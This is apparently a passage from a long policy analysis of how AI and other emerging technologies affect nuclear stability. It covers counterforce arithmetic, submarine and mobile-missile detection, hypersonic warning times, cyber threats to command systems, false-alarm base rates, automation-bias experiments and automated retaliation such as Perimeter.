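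Ellison and colleagues are worried about these technologies too, but they call much of the debate "both alarmist and unspecific". In several off-the-record meetings, senior American officials could not name one Chinese military AI programme behind their concern about stability. Secrecy might partly explain this, but their failure to name one is still a poor basis for talk of an AI arms race.

The IFSH experts don't seem uniformly negative, since their comments mention many benefits. The feedback loop is a bigger problem for treating the surveys as confirming each other. Favaro also ran the earlier King's College exercise, and the IFSH study cites both Onderco and Zutt's article and an earlier HCSS report co-written by one of Ellison's co-authors. Much of the agreement between the panels could come from experts having read the same work.

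Favaro and colleagues present the scores as expert opinion, not objective fact. They also suspect that their Western panel saw it as negative whenever Russia or China caught up with the United States.

### How the 2021 forecasts look in late 2026

The IFSH panel expected the United States, Russia and China each to be able to deploy about half of the technologies by 2030 and all of them by 2040. It predicted especially fast progress by 2030 in hypersonic weapons, directed energy and quantum technology.

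The forecast for hypersonic weapons looks accurate, although Russia had a head start and said as early as 2022 that it had used them in Ukraine. Directed energy is also developing as forecast. Ellison and colleagues report that by early 2025 the United States, Israel and South Korea had fielded directed-energy weapons against drones and other slow targets.

However, the effects that worried the panel depend on weapons that can stop ballistic missiles or blind satellites, not on lasers that shoot down drones. Ellison and colleagues still saw serious obstacles to using directed energy against fast missiles. Directed-energy weapons could therefore mature by 2030, as forecast, without yet causing the damage to stability that the panel feared.

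AI for cyber operations was the safest prediction. The experts gave identical maturity scores for both 2030 and 2040, and AI agents can already find and exploit software flaws on their own. For almost all of the technologies, the experts disagreed more about present maturity than future maturity. The scale may explain this more than the experts' foresight does, because it stops at 9 and leaves little room to disagree about technologies they expected to be fully mature.

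The forecast for quantum technology is the most likely to fail. In *The future of global conflict*, Cantafio Apitz and Marijan (2023) compared 20 reports for Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation. They found broad support for the view that many military uses of AI would be mature by 2030, but most of the reports put military quantum technology at 2040 or later. If those reports are right, the only technology that the IFSH panel thought would improve compliance with humanitarian principles will be among the last to arrive.

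## Can new technology take away a state's ability to retaliate?

The HCSS experts saw more ways for new technology to threaten a nuclear force than to protect one. Physics and arithmetic provide a partial check on that view. To escape retaliation, an attacker must find nearly every weapon and hit it before it moves or fires, then keep any surviving weapons from receiving a launch order or reaching their targets.

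### Hardening and hiding

Silos survive because they are hard. Their positions are no secret, so everything depends on how close a warhead lands. Let r be the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and let CEP (circular error probable) be the distance from the aim point within which half of all warheads land. The chance of destroying the silo is then

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

A warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying a missile silo when its lethal radius (the distance within which it would destroy the silo) equals its circular error probable, or CEP (the radius around the target within which half of such warheads land). Halving the CEP raises the chance to 94 percent. With two warheads per silo, the same improvement raises the chance from 75 to 99.6 percent, as long as the two succeed or fail independently. Doubling the lethal radius would have the same effect as halving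 the CEP, but it would take a warhead about eight times as powerful. Improving accuracy therefore threatens silos far more than increasing explosive power by the same factor.

Mobile missiles and submarines survive by hiding. Russia and China keep some missiles on large trucks that can shelter in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Missile submarines can stay submerged for months, and seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies search for them mainly by sound.

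*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) made the best-known case that hardening and concealment are both failing to protect nuclear forces. According to its abstract, more accurate weapons have undercut hardening, and a revolution in remote sensing has undercut concealment. Lieber and Press wanted the United States to get better at striking nuclear forces and not to cut its own arsenal. A letter published by the American Physical Society objected that they had not compared states' ability to hide their forces with their rivals' ability to find them. Jamming and anti-satellite weapons would improve too, so better sensors alone did not prove that the seekers would win.

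### What 95 percent success leaves behind

Even a very good attack can leave a state able to retaliate. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, five survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
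|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

As the last column helps explain, two people who disagree about survivability can both be right, because technology that would be nearly useless against a large force could be enough against a small one.

These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which is rarely true. If the 100 launchers sit in ten garrisons of ten, and the attacker destroys each garrison with probability 0.95, five launchers still survive on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 percent to 60 percent, because launchers in the same garrison are destroyed together. Other shared weaknesses, such as a radio system or type of camouflage that every launcher uses, could have the same effect.

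A single failure that affects many of the attacker's strikes can greatly increase the average number of surviving launchers while slightly reducing the chance of destroying them all. Suppose an attacker expects to destroy each of 100 launchers with probability 0.99, but there is one chance in ten that its software has mistaken decoys for half of them. The chance of total success falls only from 37 to 33 percent, but the average number of survivors rises from one to about six, because around 50 launchers survive if the software is wrong. The attacker can't learn much about this error from past exercises if the defender has kept its best decoys hidden.

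A state with several kinds of force is also harder to disarm. If the state in the 0.99 row also had four submarines at sea, and the attacker had an even chance of sinking each one, the attacker's chance of destroying everything would fall from 37 percent to about 2 percent.

Analysts disagree about how many of a state's nuclear weapons must be able to survive a first strike to deter one. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters well, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. That seems right for a government choosing between attack and peace, but it is less reassuring if the government thinks it is about to be attacked anyway.

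### Finding a missile on a truck

Satellite cameras threaten mobile missiles less than their image quality suggests. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) notes that cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that occur together about 30 percent of the time over land. Weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases showed that cameras could have seen all four at once for less than 1 percent of the year.

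Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, but they used to be too expensive for constant surveillance. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a network of 21 would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could image a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Reaching 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing roughly $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers ground at about a hundredth of the rate of those in the 2007 study, so Fetter and Sankaran think constant coverage would take hundreds or thousands of them. A superpower could afford a programme of that size.

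AI matters because people couldn't examine all those images themselves. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment said that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can analyse. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training software to recognise them. Such software could cut the area an attacker would have to search, and therefore bomb, by orders of magnitude.

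The defender can make recognition much harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked identical to an ordinary semi-truck. If 100 such launchers drove among 300,000 real trucks, software that classified 99 percent of vehicles correctly would find 99 launchers but also flag about 3,000 real trucks. With a disguise this good, even that software would fail, because camera images would show no difference between the launchers and the trucks.

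Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may help the hider more than the seeker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective and so lets deterrence hold. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of a state using generative AI to produce hundreds of fake radio transmissions for every real one. Deception also corrupts the seeker's training data. A defender can keep its best tricks for wartime, and a nuclear attack leaves no time for the software to learn from its mistakes.

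An attacker that finds a mobile launcher must still hit it before it moves away, and long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. In half an hour, a truck driving across country at 30 kilometres an hour could reach anywhere within 15 kilometres, an area of about 700 square kilometres. If one warhead covers 28 square kilometres, as in the earlier example of the scattered trucks, the attacker needs 25 to cover that area. Fetter and Sankaran likewise estimate several dozen warheads per launcher if it can leave the road, and up to a dozen if it can't. At 36 warheads each, destroying 100 launchers would take 3,600, more than twice what New START allowed either country to deploy.

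A position update five minutes before impact would shrink the circle enough that one warhead might suffice. But American nuclear missiles can't receive updates in flight, partly because officials feared that an enemy might interfere with the updates or divert a warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also can't steer once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. An attacker would therefore need a new generation of missiles as well as better sensors.

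Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that American space radar could track China's truck-mounted DF-31 missiles persistently, but concluded that their survival was still not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that most scholarship assumes crews will operate their launchers badly. Crews are much harder to track if they move in short bursts when few satellites are overhead.

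### Finding a submarine

Navies mostly hunt submarines with passive sonar, which picks up sound without giving away the listener. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking despite better signal processing, because submarines are quieter and the sea is noisier. Nuclear-powered submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has noticed the other. Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, has become more important, but hull coatings can absorb the pulses.

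AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, but only if the submarine produces clues those sensors can detect. A shallow, fast submarine can raise surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might see if its operators already knew where to point it. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves.

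Other methods detect submarines without using sound. *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that laser sensing reaches depths of up to 200 metres and that some people expect it to reach 500. Magnetic detectors have to fly low or go under water. Either method could detect a very quiet submarine, but only once a sensor had reached the right area, and American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

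Some forecasts are much bolder. The engineer David Stupples expects the oceans to become transparent in the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* says quantum sensors could nullify weapons that depend on stealth. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a Chinese plan for five layers of sensors between the seabed and space. Chinese articles claim such a system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute replied that this would take many connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how each target sounds.

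In the most recent technical review, however, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades, and Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

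Stefanick's reasoning relies heavily on geography. Russian and Chinese submarines are noisier than American ones and have to pass close to American allies, so they tend to stay in protected home waters called bastions. Sensors, mines and underwater drones are easier to install and maintain near home than off a distant enemy's coast, so most improvements benefit the defender first. The main hunters would be American attack submarines, whose number in the Atlantic and Pacific fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. In a war, the navy would also want them for many other jobs.

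But hiding has failed before. During parts of the Cold War, from about the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says this never enabled the United States to disarm the Soviet Union. But Soviet commanders were slow to adapt, and a future state could be too.

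### How much could a large lead in AI change?

Most of the reassuring arguments depend on the defender having time to respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could deny the defender that time. A longer version, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attacker might not have to track them.

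The garrison argument is strong, and it identifies the shared weakness found in the earlier arithmetic. However, preparing a large attack without alarming anyone would be difficult, and a surprise attack on garrisons would not destroy submarines already at sea. Pimpale therefore relies on missile defence to stop whatever the first strike misses. By his figures, each of the 44 American interceptors has a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. He thinks AI could make thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 space-based ones affordable.

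Missile defence looks more effective against the missiles that survive a first strike than against a full arsenal. If five single-warhead missiles survive and the defender fires eight interceptors at each warhead, it has about a 99 percent chance of stopping all five. But if each missile also releases ten convincing decoys, the defender's 44 interceptors face 55 objects. If the defender can't tell the warheads from the decoys, its chance of stopping all five warheads drops below 2 percent. AI might learn to recognise the decoys, but it would have to learn from tests that the other side controls. A state could also avoid missile defences by sending a weapon by sea or smuggling one in.

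Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI might invent methods nobody can foresee, and that very fast progress could change their conclusion. AI has already advanced faster than other forecasts predicted, so 20-year forecasts about submarines deserve some doubt too. But an algorithm can't recover a sound that never reached the microphone, and a state would still have to build 100,000 interceptors while its rivals watched. For now, the large American and Russian arsenals look secure, mostly because of submarines. China's missile trucks and submarines are less secure, and a force as small as North Korea's could be in real danger.

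### Hypersonic weapons and warning time

Hypersonic gliders reach their targets only a few minutes sooner than ballistic warheads on ordinary trajectories. Fetter and Sankaran cite modelling in which a glider covers 6,000 kilometres in 19 minutes, compared with 25 for a ballistic warhead. At 8,500 kilometres the difference is three minutes. A ballistic missile on a flatter trajectory arrives two to four minutes before the glider, and countries have been able to fire missiles that way for decades.

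Radar detects gliders later than ballistic warheads because gliders fly lower and stay below the horizon for longer. American doctrine allows the president to launch silo-based missiles under attack only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. For a Russian strike on the missile base at Minot, North Dakota, radar would detect a glider nine minutes later than a ballistic warhead, and the glider would arrive three minutes sooner. The president has to decide at least nine minutes before impact for all the missiles to escape. The president would therefore have 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed a ballistic attack, but only two after it confirmed a glider attack.

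Russia would need hundreds of long-range gliders to exploit this against 400 American silos, and American submarines could still retaliate. The United States could also accept two different satellite signals as confirmation of an attack. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that long-range gliders should strengthen deterrence because they help a retaliating state get past missile defences. Fetter and Sankaran's numbers are a good reason to discount the alarm about speed that experts expressed in the surveys.

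The numbers are less useful for judging shorter-range weapons. In *Assessing the Dangers*, Klare (2023) worries that a state could mistake hypersonic strikes on its radars and command posts early in a conventional war for the start of a nuclear attack. Fetter and Sankaran answer that uncertainty about a glider's target matters only if a state retaliates before impact, and that it may give leaders a reason to wait. That depends on leaders believing they could still retaliate after impact.

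### Blinding the satellites

The United States relies on a few large satellites in high orbits to warn of missile launches and communicate with its nuclear forces. Replacing them with many small ones would make an attack much less useful. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that with 30,000 satellites like those of SpaceX's Starlink network, about two dozen would be high in the sky above any point on Earth. SpaceX can launch 60 on one rocket to replace losses.

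Cheap satellites carry radars that look for mobile missiles. A state might therefore attack these satellites to protect its own launchers, moving them through the resulting gap in coverage. Such an attack would be especially dangerous if the satellites also carried sensors that warn of nuclear attack.

Lasers could dazzle a satellite's camera or infrared sensor without leaving debris, but they need a clear line of sight, and dazzling does not work on radar. A satellite in low orbit also passes out of view within minutes, so dazzling a large constellation would take many lasers. It is easier to keep a laser pointed at the few warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit, because they stay above the same part of the Earth.

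### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

A state could also try to block an enemy's order to retaliate. Lalwani says American nuclear command and control has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Cutting off a capital from its forces might therefore delay retaliation without preventing it.

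A network's vulnerability also depends on its layout. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider explains this using percolation theory, which studies how networks break apart as they lose connections. A network that sends everything through one efficient hub can fail all at once, while one with many paths fails gradually.

An attacker cannot safely test a cyberweapon on the real target system, because the victim could mistake the test for the start of a war. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, also stresses that gaining covert control of such systems is hard, and warns that trying can cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis.

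Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams to find out how people might behave if they had such a weapon (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had seized a border region. In a second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Schneider and colleagues randomly gave teams a cyberweapon that could probably cut off the enemy's ability to launch, a similar vulnerability in their own system, both, or neither.

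| What the team had | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Nuclear use, severe crisis | Used the cyberweapon, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Both | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | None given |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | None given |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the severe one, having a cyberweapon mattered much more than being vulnerable to one. Of the teams without the weapon, a little over 30 percent included one in their plans anyway. Forty-three teams described plans to disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyberweapon alone, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four planned such attacks without it.

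Vulnerable teams often became more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. This fits poorly with the view that fear of losing one's forces leads to a first strike. In terms of the earlier model, players responded strongly when the expected harm from striking first fell, but hardly at all when the expected harm from waiting rose. But some vulnerable teams tried to protect their deterrent by automating launch or letting junior commanders decide whether to launch, which could cause an accidental war later.

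The percentages for nuclear use are based on few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 percent is roughly six teams and 11 percent is three. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyberweapon unrealistically powerful, and no opponent responded to the players' moves. The finding about overconfidence is still credible because the descriptions of the weapon and the vulnerability were equally uncertain, but players trusted only the weapon.

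AI could make such weapons easier to build. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, but calls it an open question whether AI will ultimately help attackers or defenders more.

AI agents can already find and exploit software flaws on their own, so attacking ordinary networks, including those of nuclear forces' contractors and suppliers, will probably take less skill and money. That doesn't mean an AI could prevent nuclear retaliation. It would have to get into secret, separate and partly non-digital systems, stay hidden, and disable enough of them at the same time. Defenders can also use these agents to find flaws in their own systems. The more immediate danger may be that a leader impressed by AI's hacking skill will believe a promise that the enemy's missiles won't launch.

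### When fear is enough

A state may expand its forces long before anyone can disarm it. If it wants five launchers to survive an attack that destroys 95 percent of them, it needs 100. If its planners fear the attack could destroy 99 percent, they will ask for 500. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable state could counter constant surveillance with camouflage and decoys, but they doubt that governments will trust those measures enough to forgo a build-up.

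Dispersing the launchers is quicker, but satellites can detect them preparing to leave their garrisons, and an enemy who expects war may want to strike before they scatter. Submarines pose a similar problem. In 2018 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered". He could have meant missile defence, but if Chinese officers thought he meant hunting the submarines, they would have reason to treat any American attack submarine near a bastion as a threat to their nuclear forces, even if it was there to fight a conventional war.

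Loosening the rules for launch is the least expensive response and may be the most dangerous. In the war game, one team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on their command system. A commander who mistook a software fault for a cyberattack could have started a nuclear war.

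## Does AI in warning and command systems make nuclear war more or less likely?

Officers in a nuclear command post rely on sensor data processed by software, so a software error can make them wrong about whether a war has started. The effect of AI depends largely on the job it does. Using it to find a broken sensor or keep a radio link open probably makes nuclear war less likely. But war could become more likely if a president with five minutes left to decide is shown an AI assessment that an attack is almost certain, even if such assessments are usually right.

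### Where AI enters the chain

Five jobs lie between a rocket launch and an order to retaliate. Most of the public evidence about AI in these jobs is American, and much of it describes plans.

| Job | What it involves | Known or planned use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch | Simpler AI already works in American sensors, and a contractor has been developing machine learning to reject false tracks |
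| Fusion | Software combines data from many sensors into one picture | The Pentagon plans to use AI for this |
| Advice | Officers assess the threat and present options | The United States may add AI later; the Soviet Union used a computer program in the 1980s |
| Communication | Warnings and orders travel between leaders and forces | American officers want AI to route orders, and AI already has a role in protecting the networks |
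| Launch | Crews carry out the order | No government has announced that AI does this; the Soviet Perimeter system came closest |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says the American system has over 200 components and predicts that AI will spread from sensors to decision support as confidence grows. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to assess whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss.

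Conventional forces already use AI to combine data from many sources. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that the Maven Smart System let 20 American soldiers match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Nuclear forces may come to share the same networks. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy calls for a joint command network in which AI helps "make sense" of incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, is to integrate nuclear command and control. On a shared network, a flawed picture of events could mislead conventional and nuclear commanders at the same time.

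AI is not entering nuclear warning and command systems very fast. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that the Pentagon gives nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But there is pressure to adopt it. The head of American nuclear forces thinks the first nation to fully harness AI for sensing, analysis and command will have a "possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

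Outsiders know much less about AI in Russian and Chinese warning systems. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards launching on warning, which would make its leaders rely more on alarms. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but such a pledge still allows AI to be used in every step before the decision. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service. The other nuclear-armed states have published even less.

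The word "AI" also covers two different technologies, rule-based programs and machine learning. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that states have used rule-based programs in nuclear operations for decades. Engineers write the rules by hand, so these programs work well in predictable conditions and badly in situations they did not foresee. Machine learning derives its own rules from examples. It can handle messier data, but an opponent can fool it with specially designed inputs or corrupt the examples it learns from. It also has no real nuclear attacks to learn from, only tests and simulations.

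### Why most alarms would be false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would usually be wrong when it raised an alarm. Suppose an attack is under way in one of every 10,000 cases the system examines, and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the other cases. In a million cases, it would detect 99 of the 100 attacks but also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be true.

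If engineers cut false alarms tenfold, there would be about 100 of them alongside the 99 true ones, so about half of all alarms would be true. With the original number of false alarms, catching every attack instead of 99 percent would raise the share of true alarms only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent. Rejecting false tracks, as Northrop Grumman's software is meant to do, is therefore much more useful for making alarms reliable than increasing the sensors' sensitivity.

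| How often an attack is under way | Chance that an alarm is true, with 0.1% false alarms | Chance that an alarm is true, with 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 cases | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 cases | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 cases | 91% | 99% |

The same alarm is much more likely to be real in the middle of a war than on a quiet day, so leaders are right to take it more seriously then. But they have to guess how likely an attack is. If they guess 1 in 100 when the true chance is 1 in 10,000, they will treat a probable malfunction as an almost certain attack.

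A second sensor makes alarms much more reliable if it fails independently of the first. Requiring alarms from two such systems raises the chance that an alarm is true from 9 to 99 percent. The American rule that both satellites and radars must confirm an attack follows this logic. But suppose one AI program interprets both sets of data, and one in ten of its false alarms appears in both. The chance that a joint alarm is true then falls to about 50 percent, although the officers still see two confirmations.

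### Petrov's five missiles

On September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the alarm was false and did not report an attack. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radars did not confirm the launch. The alarm contained none of this context. A programmer could write a rule that treats five missiles as suspicious, but only by anticipating the problem. Petrov's superiors might also have waited for the radars if he had reported an attack, so nobody can be sure that he alone prevented a war.

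*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Even without giving a false alarm itself, VRYAN was dangerous because it made an attack seem more likely, which made any false alarm easier to believe.

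### Do people trust the machine too much?

A more accurate warning system can increase the risk of war if people's trust in it grows faster than its accuracy. Suppose an old system gives 1,000 false alarms and officers believe 1 percent of them, or ten. A new system gives only 100, but officers trust it more and believe 20 percent, or 20. The number of mistakes doubles even though the new system gives a tenth as many false alarms. Some of the added trust is justified, because half of the new system's alarms are true, but that is still far too unreliable a basis for launching nuclear weapons.

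Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made this error more often with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officers who rarely see false alarms also get little practice in rejecting them.

Militaries have made mistakes both by relying on automated systems and by rejecting their output. In 2003, errors by the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents in which American forces killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

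Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people follow such advice. Their 9,000 participants came in equal numbers from the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser was well tested or still in training.

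They did so in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge produces the most reliance on AI.

That is plausible, but changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of bias, since the advice was often right. Participants also had good reason to listen to almost anyone, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. A trained warning officer would have less reason to defer.

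Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those rounds included many in which the AI was right, but among rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

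The cadets also took testing into account, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging, but they were students taking a survey for a little course credit. Officers in a warning centre would have less evidence for judging the system, because nobody can test it against a real nuclear attack.

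Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, which would make distrust the bigger problem. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and keeping that answer is not a rejection of the advice. The analysis covers 1,592 easier rounds from the public sample, close to the total of about 1,560 that the sample should have produced with AI advice.

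### Fabricated media

Fake video, audio and documents could make a false alarm more convincing even if no one tampers with the sensors. If a forged recording of enemy generals raises a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before an alarm, the alarm will seem 91 percent likely to be true, rather than 9 percent.

Cruder fakes have already fooled officials and news outlets. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets reported it as real.

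Fusion software, which combines reports from many sources, could make a fake look better supported than it is. If 50 accounts post the same video, it may count them as 50 pieces of evidence, and a short summary for a president may not mention where they came from. Fact-checkers can expose most fakes within hours, but a leader deciding whether to launch on warning has minutes. A fake alone is still unlikely to cause a nuclear launch, because satellites and radars would show no attack. It is more dangerous if it arrives during real fighting or shortly before a sensor fails.

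### What AI could improve

The best argument for using AI in warning systems is that existing systems make mistakes too. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused American warning displays to show large numbers of Soviet missiles that did not exist. Agahi suggests that AI could recognise unusual sensor readings and alert operators that the equipment is at fault. It could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles.

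AI could also give leaders more time. In the earlier example of a hypersonic attack on Minot, the president had only two minutes to decide after radar confirmation. If software saved three minutes of sorting and checking, the president could have five. But a military could instead use the faster processing to prepare a launch sooner, and American officers quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* hope that AI will speed up decision-making.

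More reliable communication may be the safest benefit of AI in command systems. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation could help orders get through when an attack has damaged the network. A government confident that its orders will arrive has less reason to launch on warning or let junior commanders fire on their own authority. Engineers can also test this use of AI by checking whether messages arrive intact, and they can test fault detection by breaking sensors on purpose. They have no comparable test for advice about whether a rival is about to start a nuclear war, so the case for AI is weakest there.

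### Perimeter and automated retaliation

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was the Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders' deaths. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it transferred the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, so a human still made the final decision.

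Perimeter could improve crisis stability by allowing Soviet leaders who trusted it to wait out an alarm, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. The system also reacted to explosions instead of warnings, so a false report of incoming missiles would not have been enough to set it off. But an officer cut off from Moscow would have had few ways to check whether the attack it detected was real.

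Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, want the United States to build its own automated system for nuclear retaliation because faster and stealthier weapons leave less time to respond. They underrate American submarines, which could retaliate after an attack without such a system. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their ability to retaliate to be most interested in risky automation. On that reasoning, a country with a small or vulnerable arsenal is more likely than the United States to build one.

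A government could also automate its weapons to threaten others. A threat of nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the launch decision to a computer has a similar effect, because a computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to.

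The test used a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Every participant first read an ambiguous warning, then an explicit nuclear threat in which either Putin would decide whether to launch or an AI system would launch automatically.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. Explicit threats, whether automated or left to Putin's decision, raised the share who thought Russian nuclear use was likely from 35 to 56 percent and reduced support for crossing Putin's red line from 54 to 45 percent. Automating the threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by 13. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 11 percent when Putin would decide.

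A second study, with about 1,060 participants, removed a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz gave the scenario to 117 members of the British parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

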